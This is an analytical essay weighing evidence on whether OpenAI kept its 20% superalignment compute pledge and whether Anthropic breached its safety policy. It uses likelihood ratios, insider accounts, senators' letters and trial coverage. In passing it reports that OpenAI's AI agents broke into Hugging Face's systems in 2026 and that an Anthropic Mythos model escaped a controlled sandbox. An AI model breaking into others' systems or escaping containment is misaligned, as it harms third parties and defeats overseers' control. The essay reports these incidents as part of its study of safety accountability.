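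A verdict on the merits would not have settled the compute question either. Musk's claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, concerned promises he said the founders had made about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that one of OpenAI's lawyers said in closing arguments that no evidence showed Musk had attached restrictions to his donations. According to the same lawyer, the donations had ended by September 2020. That was almost three years before the 20% pledge, so Musk can't have donated because of it.

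The remedies Musk requested also didn't concern compute. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* lists tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the company's for-profit conversion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. A jury could have granted or refused all of these without learning how much compute the superalignment team had. The verdict was just as likely whether OpenAI delivered 20% or 1%, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

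The jury didn't hear the magazine's findings during Altman's cross-examination either, because the judge quickly stopped Musk's lawyer when he tried to bring up the New Yorker profile, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. The judge's intervention isn't evidence for or against the profile's accuracy. Courts are wary of a reporter's account of what unnamed people said, because nobody can cross-examine those people.

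The trial did produce a good example of the difference between a warning and evidence of a breach. Stuart Russell, an eminent computer scientist at Berkeley, testified under oath for Musk about the dangers of a race to build AGI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that Musk's lawyers still had to connect those dangers to specific decisions or documents at OpenAI. Brundage's statement about readiness and Coxon's about gambling with people's lives need the same kind of connection before they can show a breach.

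### What closing the team adds

OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team is the public event that bears most directly on the pledge. In his AXRP interview of July 2023, Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. OpenAI broke up the team created for this ten months later. If the company meant to spend a fifth of its 2023 compute on the problem, it would need people to use it, and it had just dispersed the group with the best claim to that compute.

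An observer could still count this event twice. OpenAI disbanded the team after both leaders had left, and partly because they had left. Many companies would reorganise a team of 25 that had just lost both its leaders, including companies that meant to keep their promises. An observer who has already raised the probability of a breach because Leike resigned and complained about compute should therefore raise it less for the closure than if the team had closed without those departures.

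OpenAI's next steps would be more revealing. If it had named another team to take over the research and the remaining compute, the closure would look like a reorganisation. Outsiders could also look for published experiments that needed many chips, though a company can keep such work secret and a well-supplied team can fail to produce any. Kahn mentions only one superalignment paper, from December 2023. That fits his sources' account of a team without enough compute, but it would also fit a new team still getting started.

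OpenAI's closure of its AGI readiness team later in 2024 is weaker evidence, because the company had not promised that team a share of its compute. The closure is relevant to how seriously OpenAI took Brundage's concerns, but it did not breach the 20% pledge.

### Misbehaving agents and hindsight

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. These cases support Brundage's claim that no company was ready for AGI, since a company that can't reliably contain its agents in 2026 was hardly ready for something more capable in October 2024. But they don't show that OpenAI broke a promise, because it hadn't promised to be ready by then.

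Later safety incidents are also poor evidence of whether OpenAI supplied the compute it promised. The 20% was for research on controlling AI much smarter than humans. That research could have received all the promised compute and still failed, or succeeded without preventing a break-in caused by careless security. Suppose the chance of at least one serious incident by late 2026 was 60% if OpenAI gave the research far too little compute and 50% if it gave the full amount. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so an observer who was initially 50% confident that OpenAI had fallen far short should move to about 55% after seeing an incident.

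An incident can lead investigators to a broken promise when the promise covers the safeguard that failed. If a laboratory that promised yearly visits by outside inspectors has a fire, someone may check the visitors' book. The fire alone doesn't show that the inspectors stayed away, since they could have come and missed the fault. Similarly, if OpenAI had promised a particular control on its agents and the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that nobody had switched it on, OpenAI would have broken its promise even if no agent had ever escaped.

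People find this hard to keep in mind because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. A reader who knows about the break-in may find a warning of it in Brundage's essay, though he wrote nothing about agents attacking another company's servers. He wrote "not ready" without giving a date or describing what would go wrong. Almost any bad news about AI would seem to confirm his claim, so any one piece of bad news confirms it only slightly.

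Hindsight can also change how people remember the promise. After a frightening incident, people easily misremember a pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date" as a promise to keep AI under control, which the incident then seems to break. Hindsight affects which warnings people remember, too. If five people leave a company, each predicting a different disaster, and one of those disasters happens, the press will interview the person who predicted it.

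A simple precaution is to write down what the departure statement gives reason to expect, and by when, before looking at later events. Leike's complaint about compute gives reason to expect rejected requests and a small budget in the months before May 2024, and Kahn's sources described both. The complaint gives no reason to expect a break-in at Hugging Face two years later.

Hindsight can affect witnesses too. Kahn's sources spoke within days of the team's closure. Farrow and Marantz's article appeared almost two years later, when former employees could have read many times that OpenAI broke its word. The article's sources may still remember the percentage accurately, as people do remember numbers they fought over. But the earlier account is safer evidence that the team received far less than 20%, and a quarterly budget from the autumn of 2023 would be better than either.

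## Weighing the company's reply

OpenAI could settle much of the dispute over its 20% pledge by publishing its alignment budgets. It has answered questions about the pledge several times since May 2024 without publishing them. Its answers are still evidence, because there are things a company can safely say only if it kept its promise.

| Reply | What it concedes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | OpenAI to Fortune, May 2024 |
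| Thanks and a change of subject | Nothing, though it leaves the complaint uncontested | Altman and Brockman on Leike, May 2024 |
| Denial of a side point | Nothing directly, but the main charge goes unanswered | OpenAI on who got the better chips, 2026 |
| A new reading of the pledge | Perhaps that the company would fail on the old reading | OpenAI to five senators, July 2024 |
| "It was never realistic" | That the company did not deliver what people expected | Murati to Leike, reportedly |
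| Direct denial with figures | Nothing, and outsiders can check it | None on the 20% pledge |
| Agreement | Only what the critic actually claimed | Anthropic staff on Coxon, September 2026 |

A vague reply from the company means more when the accusation was specific. Managers can hardly produce a document to disprove an employee's claim that they don't care about safety. But if the employee writes that they cancelled the inspectors' spring visit, and that were false, they could produce the visitors' book. A reply that only praises the company's safety record then begins to look evasive.

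### OpenAI's replies in May 2024

Altman's first response to Leike's resignation was friendly. He wrote on X, "he's right we have a lot more to do," and promised a longer post. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that he and Brockman published it on Saturday 18 May, the day after Leike's thread.

A forum repost, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, reproduces the full text of the reply. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and made three general points: OpenAI had raised awareness of what AGI might bring, it had laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely, and its safety work would have to keep up with each new model. They did not mention compute or the 20%.

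The post's omission of the 20% pledge is weaker evidence of a breach than it looks. Leike had not mentioned the 20% either, and Kahn's article about the shortfall came out three days after the post. A company that was keeping its pledge could easily have written the same post.

Kahn may also have read too much into the two men's post in seeing a shift from theory towards testing current models. They called for "rigorous testing", but they also wrote that OpenAI would "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales". They named scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise other AI, as a hard problem that still needed solving. It had been on the superalignment team's research agenda in 2023. So they did not announce an end to the research that the pledge was meant to fund, though they did not say how many chips it would get.

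Kahn's article made a much more precise charge, and neither OpenAI nor McGrew and Murati, the two executives his sources named, responded to his requests for comment. Quartz reported only that OpenAI "did not immediately respond" to a request, so the company may have answered later. OpenAI did respond to another accusation that week, denying that it had copied the actress Scarlett Johansson's voice for its chatbot and explaining that it had hired someone else. But a film star's complaint about a new product is more urgent for a press office than a question about last year's research budget.

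On the day Kahn's article came out, OpenAI also published a safety update for an AI summit in Seoul. The update (OpenAI, 2024) listed ten practices, some of them quite specific. For example, OpenAI said it would not release a model that crossed a stated risk threshold until safeguards had brought the risk back down. The list did not include the 20% pledge, which would have been an impressive addition if the company was keeping it. The update also said that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI", a claim that became important later.

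### How OpenAI restated the pledge to senators

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". They wanted to know what steps it was taking if so, or the real percentage if not.

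The senators' question was too easy, because OpenAI had to give a number only if it answered no. They also loosened the pledge. Although they cited the 2023 announcement in a footnote, they wrote "AI safety" where OpenAI had written "superintelligence alignment", and they left out that the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a letter at the end of the month. NDTV summarised it as a promise to keep allocating 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon himself wrote more broadly that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Altman made a similar statement on X, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

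| Term | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | "20%" | "at least 20 percent" | "at least 20%" |
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | Resources "we had secured" | "the computing resources" |
| Purpose | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "AI safety" | "safety efforts" |
| Who does the work | A new team, with many others contributing | The whole company | The whole company |
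| Period | Four years | "a multi-year period" | None given |

Kwon was right that OpenAI had not promised the compute to a single team, but he also changed its purpose to "AI safety". The 2023 text doesn't support that change, because OpenAI kept the promised research separate from its work on misuse, bias and current models. "AI safety" could include all of that work, and even the daily running of safeguards. For example, OpenAI said in its Seoul update that it used GPT-4 to help make content moderation decisions, each of which uses some compute, and it had more than a hundred million users at the time.

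Suppose a company had 100 chips in July 2023, and a year later uses 3 for superintelligence alignment, 7 for testing new models and 12 for moderating users' conversations. It is spending 22 chips on safety, so it can truthfully say that it has met the restated pledge. On the 20%-a-year reading of the original, it is 17 chips short. If its user numbers then double and moderation needs 24 chips, the company's safety total rises to 34 without anyone running a single new alignment experiment. (Kwon introduced the commitment as a way to further OpenAI's safety research, so he may not have meant to count moderation. Altman's "safety efforts" has no such limit.)

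Changing the pledge's period from four years to "a multi-year period" makes the pledge harder to test, because the new wording sets no end date. Under the original wording, an outsider can ask in July 2027 whether OpenAI delivered.

Altman's version also omits what the 20% is a percentage of, which changes the amount. If the company's compute had grown from 100 chips to 500, Kwon's wording would require 20 chips and Altman's, read literally, would require 100. He almost certainly did not mean to promise five times as much in a post on X, and it would be unfair to hold him to that. But he introduced the sentence with "as we said last july", so a reader who hadn't seen the announcement would think that OpenAI had used this wording from the beginning.

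OpenAI presented a wider purpose as what it had always meant. Neither man described any of this as a change, so OpenAI did not openly revise its pledge as Anthropic did, and outsiders should keep judging OpenAI's conduct by the 2023 text.

The restatement is moderate evidence of a breach. If OpenAI had been giving superintelligence alignment a fifth of its 2023 compute, Kwon could have said so. A company giving it less would have a strong reason to talk about AI safety in general. However, Kwon was answering senators who had already written "AI safety", and lawyers tend to prefer broad wording even when the narrow version is true.

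His statement that OpenAI was upholding the commitment also deserves some weight in the company's favour, because a false answer to five senators is riskier than one to a reporter. The statement is fair evidence that, by some way of counting, OpenAI's safety work was on course for 20% of the 2023 total, but it is only weak evidence about the research the company had named.

### The claim that the pledge was never realistic

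The most damaging reply was apparently private. According to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Leike complained to Murati about the team's compute, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

If Murati did say this, she conceded more than OpenAI has in public. She explained why Leike should not expect his team to get its share, whereas an executive who believed the team was getting it would have told him so. She was also in a position to know, since Kahn's sources said she was involved in refusing the team's requests for extra chips.

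The passage paraphrases her, though, and doesn't identify who described the conversation. Leike is the most likely source, because he took part in it and spoke to the magazine on the record. If he was the source, the passage doesn't independently support his complaint. Murati left OpenAI in 2024 to start her own AI company, so a reporter could ask her to confirm the account, although a confidentiality clause may still bind her.

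Murati's meaning is also uncertain. She could have meant that 20% in every year, or 20% for one team, was unrealistic, while thinking that OpenAI could provide a smaller amount or deliver it later. The remark also does not prove that the promise was insincere in July 2023. Other executives may have believed in it, and Murati may have reached her view only when the chips ran short.

Murati's remark is hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter, since a company can't easily uphold a commitment that was never realistic. Both statements could be true if Murati was talking about the superalignment team and Kwon about all safety work. The team would still have had a shortfall, and OpenAI's defence would depend entirely on reading the commitment as covering all safety work.

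OpenAI chose the number, so calling it "unrealistic" is also a poor excuse. Mowshowitz writes that he is especially angry at people who propose a promise, let others act on it, and then explain that it could never have been kept. His objection is sound, though his anger is not evidence about the chips. In July 2023, OpenAI knew far better than the researchers who relied on its announcement how much computing power it had.

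The same passage reports OpenAI's denial that it kept better hardware for work that made money, but no denial that the team had only 1–2% of the company's compute. Magazines usually put their main claims to a company before publication, so OpenAI probably had the chance to contest the percentage. Writers also shorten replies, though, so OpenAI may have given a fuller answer that was not printed. The missing denial makes the figure a little more credible but does not confirm it.

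### When a missing record counts against a company

OpenAI has the budgets that would show how much compute its alignment researchers received, and nobody outside the company has seen them. When a party in a court case controls a document and fails to produce it without a good reason, a judge or jury may sometimes assume that the document would have hurt that party. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, and it rests on the observation that people who have a record proving them right usually show it.

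OpenAI has shown such a record in another dispute. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, once sat on OpenAI's board. The New Yorker reported that he voted against a new corporate structure and that OpenAI recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. According to the article, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the company replied that several employees remembered him abstaining, and it supplied the minutes. The minutes can't settle the dispute, because their accuracy is what is disputed. But by supplying them, OpenAI showed that it will give a magazine internal documents when it thinks they help its case. The passage on compute gives no sign that it offered any.

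How much this should count depends on how often an innocent company would also withhold the record. Suppose a company that broke its pledge would publish its figures only 1% of the time. A company that kept its pledge would publish them 20% of the time, since compute budgets are commercially sensitive and its lawyers would usually object. The likelihood ratio for a missing figure is then

**0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2**

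and an observer who started at 50% should move to about 55%. Now suppose the company has an easy way to answer without revealing anything valuable, and that a company that kept its pledge would use it 60% of the time. The ratio becomes 0.99 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.5, and the observer should move to about 71%.

OpenAI had easier ways to answer. The senators had asked for a percentage if the answer was no, and a percentage reveals much less than a count of chips. The company could also let an auditor read the budgets and publish only whether they met each reading of the pledge, or let Leike disclose his own team's share. Secrecy also becomes a weaker excuse with time, because a rival would learn little today from how OpenAI divided the computing power it had in July 2023.

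There are still good reasons to be cautious about inferring a shortfall from OpenAI's refusals to answer. Companies often ignore press questions, even ones they could answer to their advantage, and OpenAI had no legal duty to answer Kahn. A letter from five senators carries more pressure than a reporter's email, but it doesn't legally require an answer either. Several refusals may also come from a single policy of never discussing compute, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. The refusals can be some evidence of a shortfall, but only someone who saw the budget can say whether the team had 2% or 12%.

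The inference should also extend only to what the company held back. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident. Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter to OpenAI, published by his office, that "six days of supervised access" for investigators the company had picked was no substitute for public release. The investigators could not see all of the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. An observer may reasonably wonder about the missing output and the days outside that period, but should not treat the records that investigators did see as if OpenAI had hidden them too. Logs of a break-in might also help other attackers, which is a better reason for secrecy than any that applies to an old compute budget.

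### When a company's own people agree with the critic

Jacob Coxon got a very different response from the one Leike received. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

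This strongly supports Coxon's report that people building AI are more frightened than they sound in public. It gives much weaker support to Coxon's judgement that neither company is acting responsibly. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger as adding, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", which is close to the opposite. Someone who cites Hubinger as agreeing with the whole thread attributes to him an opinion about his employer that he took care not to express.

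Hubinger, who leads the work, also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. That would show a breach only if Anthropic had promised to have such a plan by September 2026. Without that promise, Hubinger could have written the same words whether or not Anthropic had kept every commitment in its policy, so the likelihood ratio for a breach is about 1.

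Neither researcher was speaking for the company. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the company's official statement to CBS was a stock line that its safeguards were among the industry's strongest. When three outlets asked OpenAI for a comment, it declined, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution". An outsider who read only the official replies would have missed nearly all the useful information.

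Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's statement. He reportedly told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compares Coxon's thread with an essay Amodei had published the day before, and finds that they agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. Amodei wanted to slow development, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

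paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement cost him nothing. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and few chief executives would choose that moment to endorse a former employee who called the company irresponsible. But admitting to fear was easier for the head of a company known for warning about AI than admitting to a missed safety test would have been.

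In a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He was accusing companies of misdescribing the dangers of their technology. If he is right, the public has reason to distrust what they say about risk. Readers could mistake these words, his strongest, for an admission of broken safety pledges, but a company can play down a danger and still carry out every test it promised.

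OpenAI's answer to David Robinson the following month was much more guarded and contained nothing to check. The News International reported that the company said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. OpenAI had responded in the same tone in August 2024 to news of its safety researchers leaving, telling Fortune (2024) that it was "proud of our track record", which also gave readers nothing to check.

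In Robinson's case, the vagueness of OpenAI's reply shouldn't count as evidence of a breach, because he hadn't accused the company of breaking a particular rule. But the reply doesn't address his criticism either. He objected to the method it describes, which is finding problems and, in the words Bot Mutiny quotes, "improving its guardrails in response".

OpenAI could have given a better answer by pointing to its recent actions. In the weeks before the essay, The News International reports, it cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced systems. Those decisions required far more sacrifice than a spokesperson's statement, so they are better evidence that the company was taking the danger seriously that autumn. Robinson could reply that a careful company would have found the problems before it needed to stop.

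## Combining the evidence into a verdict: three worked cases

People who say that OpenAI broke its 20% pledge may mean that the superalignment team received far less than 20% of the compute, that OpenAI had breached the text of the pledge by May 2024, or that it has since abandoned the pledge. A reader can be nearly sure of the first claim and still undecided about the other two. The statements by Miles Brundage and Jacob Coxon are easier to judge, because neither alleged a breach.

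### How much compute the superalignment team received

"Far less than 20%" needs a numerical cutoff before we can assign it a probability. Here it means an average, over the team's ten months, of under 10% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The likelihood ratios below are illustrative and apply to a shortfall that large.

| Evidence | Ratio | Cautious ratio | Why the ratio isn't higher |
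|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's report of a shortage | 2 | 1.5 | Researchers with plenty of chips often want more |
| Kahn's half-dozen sources | 5 | 3 | They are anonymous and may have relied on the same budget figures |
| The New Yorker's sources in 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | Some may also have spoken to Kahn, and Leike may be one of them |
| No figure in OpenAI's reply | 1.5 | 1.2 | AI companies seldom publish compute budgets |
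| **All four multiplied** | **30** | **8.1** | |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the rows above it. The New Yorker's sources get a 2 because most of what they said had already been reported. A reader who had never seen Kahn's article should give them a higher ratio.

With a product of 30, an observer who started at 50% should end at 97%, and one who started at 30% should end at 93%. The cautious values give 89% and 78%.

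Kahn's sources matter most. The observer who started at 30% reaches 93% with all the evidence, but only 72% without those sources. Removing Leike's thread, the evidence most people quote, lowers the result only to 87%, so the case for a shortfall doesn't depend on it.

The calculation is more sensitive to whether the sources are independent. In the worst case, everyone who spoke to either publication was repeating Leike's account. The ratio for all the insiders together might then be 3. Multiplying by the cautious 1.2 for OpenAI's reply gives 3.6, which puts the two observers' probabilities at 78% and 61%. A shortfall is still more likely than not, but these probabilities wouldn't justify stating it as a fact. The worst case is unlikely because Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began.

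An observer would end below 50% only by starting with a prior below about 3% with the main values, or below 11% with the cautious ones. A prior that low is hard to justify, because OpenAI's announcement said it expected "many teams" to contribute to the research. The superalignment team might therefore have received less than the full 20% even if everything had gone to plan.

A probability of around 90% seems fair. The shortfall is very likely, though records that OpenAI has not released could still disprove it.

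### Whether OpenAI had breached the pledge by May 2024

OpenAI could have broken its pledge by May 2024 only on the strict reading, which required it to keep 20% of its July 2023 compute available to alignment research throughout the four years. If it owed yearly totals or could deliver the compute late in the period, no deadline had passed.

Other teams must also have failed to make up the difference. A 90% chance that they failed seems reasonable, since nobody has publicly identified a team that made it up. The calculation is then:

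**chance of breach = chance that the strict reading is right × chance of the shortfall × 0.9**

| Confidence in the strict reading | If the shortfall is 89% likely | If it is 97% likely | If it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% | 45% |
| 90% | 72% | 79% | 81% |

The answer changes by a few points across a row but more than quadruples down a column, so another ten insiders who remembered the shortage would hardly help. A single email from July 2023 setting out the delivery schedule could settle most of the argument.

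A little evidence makes it less plausible that OpenAI planned to deliver the chips late. If that had been the plan, its executives could simply have told Leike to wait until 2026. But one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how the company would count the 20%, and Mira Murati reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic. This doesn't show that OpenAI adopted the strict reading instead, because the company may have announced a round number without choosing any schedule.

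If OpenAI never chose a reading, the "50%" in the table doesn't refer to any fact. Separate verdicts are then more honest: by May 2024, OpenAI had very probably breached the pledge on the strict reading and had not breached it on the others. Kahn's headline said OpenAI "never delivered" the promised compute. That was probably true of the team, but on one reading his article reports, it was three years too early to judge the pledge.

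### Whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge

A company has abandoned a pledge when it no longer intends to keep it, which can happen long before the deadline. Whether OpenAI has done so depends mainly on what the pledged compute was for. OpenAI has plainly not given up on the general "safety efforts" in Altman's August 2024 post, which NDTV reproduces, and a company with hundreds of millions of users hardly could. It is harder to tell whether it still intends to spend a fifth of its 2023 compute on controlling AI much smarter than humans, as it originally announced.

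The teams closest to that work have not lasted. The Next Web, in its report on the departure of OpenAI's safety head, calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". The team must therefore have started around October 2024, about five months after Superalignment closed. Whether it ever received any of the promised compute is more important, but unknown.

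OpenAI's comments to the New Yorker in 2026 also suggest a loss of interest. Tech Brew reports that when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative may not have recognised the phrase "existential safety", since few people have it in their job titles, but the reply is still odd for a company that is supposed to be spending heavily on preventing human extinction.

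Jason Kwon's assurance to senators that OpenAI was upholding the commitment points the other way, so it deserves a ratio below 1. An illustrative calculation might use 1.5 for the closure of Superalignment (low, because both its leaders had just left), 1.3 for the closure of Mission Alignment, 1.5 for the remarks in 2026 and 0.7 for Kwon's letter:

**1.5 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 0.7 ≈ 2**

This raises an observer's estimate from 50% to 67%, or from 30% to 47% for someone who started out more doubtful. After reading everything, two reasonable people could still disagree about whether the company abandoned its pledge, though not about whether it fell short.

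OpenAI also has until July 2027 to prove its critics wrong. A named superintelligence alignment team with a large budget would be strong evidence that OpenAI has not abandoned the pledge. If no such team exists by the spring, it will be much harder to deny that the company has abandoned it.

### Brundage and readiness for AGI

Brundage's statement can be excellent evidence that no frontier company was ready for AGI in October 2024 without being evidence that OpenAI broke a pledge. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that none was ready, and thinks Brundage was ten times as likely to make the statement if that was true as if it was false. The observer should then be 91% confident that none was ready. The probability that OpenAI broke a pledge to be ready doesn't change, because OpenAI made no such pledge.

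Even if OpenAI had made the most natural version of the missing promise, to be ready before it deployed AGI, being completely unprepared in October 2024 would not have broken it, because OpenAI had not deployed AGI.

Brundage's essay does give reporters grounds to ask OpenAI which gaps in its readiness it has closed since he told executives and the board about them. The answer would be useful even though no pledge requires the company to give one.

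Brundage also gives policymakers a reason to ask for the missing promise. It would need to be specific, because "We will be ready for AGI" would be almost useless. A company could promise that before it deploys a model with a specified capability, it will have an outside auditor confirm that certain safeguards work and will publish the auditor's conclusion. Anyone could then check whether the auditor's report came out before the model did.

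### Coxon and Anthropic's safety policy

Coxon's remark to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors barely changes the probability that the company broke its policy. Suppose he had a 90% chance of noticing nothing if Anthropic broke its policy while he was there, and a 97% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.93, so an observer who thought a breach 10% likely should lower that to about 9%.

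The old promise to pause no longer applied by then, and readers who rely on press summaries could easily misjudge what it had required. Semafor described it as requiring Anthropic to stop training beyond a threshold "unless it could be certain that AI would be safe". No company can be certain of that, so on this wording Anthropic would have broken the promise as soon as a model crossed the threshold. The written policy required specific safeguards, which a company could have had in place without being certain that its AI was safe.

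Semafor's reporting gives some support to the complaint that Anthropic let people believe in a firmer promise. Semafor reports that a board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Oliver Habryka said that employees had used the same image to assure him the old policy was binding. If the board member also saw the old policy as binding, the people who relied on it were not being naive.

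Any test of Anthropic's conduct during Coxon's roughly four months has to use the terms that applied then. Anthropic's list of versions shows that version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, version 3.3 on 26 May, and version 3.4 on 8 July. Outsiders can still check some parts of the rewritten policy. Version 3.0 has sections on when Anthropic must produce its Risk Reports, what it may redact from them, and when outside reviewers get access. A late or missing report would be much better evidence of a breach than anything in Coxon's thread.

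In a less quoted remark, Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. This may matter because Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if its rivals all have strong safety measures. A company that overestimates its rivals, or distrusts them too much, will seldom think either condition is met, so it could race ahead without breaking the policy. Coxon's remark is only an impression, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask how Anthropic judges whether it is ahead.

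Later readers may also connect Coxon's resignation to incidents he wasn't there for. Stanciuc notes that a version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a controlled sandbox in April 2026, but Coxon probably joined the following month. An investigator would have to compare the escape with the containment rules in force in April, and Coxon's thread would not help with that comparison.

An outsider may conclude that Coxon was sincerely afraid, that senior colleagues shared much of his fear, and that he expected competition to lead to corner-cutting. It would be wrong to conclude either that Anthropic had already cut corners or that it had followed every rule.

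### The verdicts and what would change them

| Claim | Verdict | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superalignment team received far less than 20% | Very likely true | About 90%; from 78% to 97% in the main calculations | Quarterly budgets showing a share above 10% of the July 2023 compute |
| OpenAI had breached the pledge by May 2024 | Depends on the reading | 80–87% on the strict reading; no breach yet on the others | A delivery schedule from July 2023, or proof that other teams made up the shortfall |
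| OpenAI has abandoned the pledge | Somewhat more likely than not, if the compute was for superintelligence alignment | 47–67% | A large alignment budget in the year to July 2027, or an internal decision to drop the pledge |
| OpenAI broke a promise to be ready for AGI | No such promise to break | High | A document in which OpenAI promised a testable form of readiness by a date that has passed |
| Anthropic breached its pause pledge by withdrawing it | No, this was a public revision | High | A record that it trained a model in violation of the old rule before 24 February 2026 |
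| Anthropic breached its policy while Coxon worked there | His statement doesn't show it | High about the statement, low about what happened | A missed report, a skipped review or a first-hand account of either |

### Do the numbers give false precision?

Nobody can tell whether Kahn's article deserves a 5 or a 4, and a reader who sees "97%" may mistake it for a measurement. This is a good reason to publish the 97% only with a range and the inputs.

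Each cautious ratio is 20–40% lower than the main one, and together they cut the product by almost three quarters, from 30 to 8.1. Yet the observer who started at 50% still ends at 89%, down from 97%, so the verdict on the shortfall changes much less than the odds behind it. The verdict on abandonment is less secure, because a change of prior moves it from one side of 50% to the other. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows this difference, which someone who used only words might have missed by calling both claims "probable".

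A worse problem is that people can adjust the ratios until they get the answer they want. Writing the ratios down makes this easier to catch, though it doesn't prevent it. A critic of OpenAI who gives Leike's one sentence a ratio of 20 has to explain why a team leader with plenty of chips would almost never complain about a shortage. It also helps if someone who expects the opposite result chooses the ratios independently.

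Assigning a probability to the strict reading makes sense if OpenAI privately chose a schedule, but not if the dispute is over how a fair reader should interpret an unclear sentence.

### Does demanding proof favour the company?

OpenAI holds the budgets, so a rule of "no documents, no accusation" would let it escape criticism by keeping them private. The objection is right, and it is why the calculation counts the missing figure against the company. But a single standard of proof for every purpose would be a mistake, because a wrong accusation does much more harm than an unnecessary question. A simple rule is to act when

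**chance of a breach > harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of failing to act)**

Suppose a needless request for OpenAI's percentages does 1 unit of harm, and failing to ask when there was a breach does 4. A senator should ask whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If a false public accusation does nine times as much harm as withholding a true one, the threshold for accusing is 90%. A 44% chance, the middle figure in the table of readings, easily justifies asking for the percentages but doesn't justify publicly accusing OpenAI of a breach.

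Companies shouldn't benefit from vague drafting either. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. Applying that rule to OpenAI would favour the strict reading and put the chance of a breach by May 2024 at 80–87%. The rule is about who should bear the consequences of unclear wording and is not evidence of what OpenAI meant, so a critic who relies on it should say so.

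Counting only proven breaches would also penalize companies for making precise pledges. Anthropic's policy was specific enough to show that its evaluations were late, while OpenAI's compute pledge set no schedule that it could be shown to have missed. Anthropic would therefore rank below OpenAI on these two pledges, even though Anthropic's lapse was trivial and OpenAI's shortfall was probably enormous.

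### Wording for journalists and policymakers

The AP story by Huamani (2026) opens by reporting that Coxon resigned over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. That sentence attributes the judgement to Coxon without presenting it as a finding. The examples below do the same at different levels of confidence. The 3% figure in the first row is invented.

| Level of confidence | A journalist could write | A policymaker could write |
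|---|---|---|
| Records settle the matter | "OpenAI's budgets show that the superalignment team received 3% of the July 2023 compute." | "OpenAI gave the team 3%. It should explain why." |
| About 80–95% | "OpenAI gave its superalignment team far less than 20% of its compute, according to people familiar with the team's work." | "Several insiders describe a large shortfall. OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm or refute it." |
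| About 55–80% | "OpenAI appears to have dropped its plan to spend a fifth of its 2023 compute on controlling superintelligence. In 2024 it said it was upholding the pledge." | "There are signs that OpenAI has dropped the original plan. It should say which team is now responsible for it." |
| The verdict depends on the reading | "Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on whether it owed the compute throughout the four years or only by 2027." | "The pledge gave no schedule. OpenAI should disclose any that it adopted." |
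| The statement doesn't show a breach | "Coxon called Anthropic irresponsible but said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors." | "Coxon's warning is a reason to examine competitive pressure. It is not a finding that Anthropic broke its policy." |
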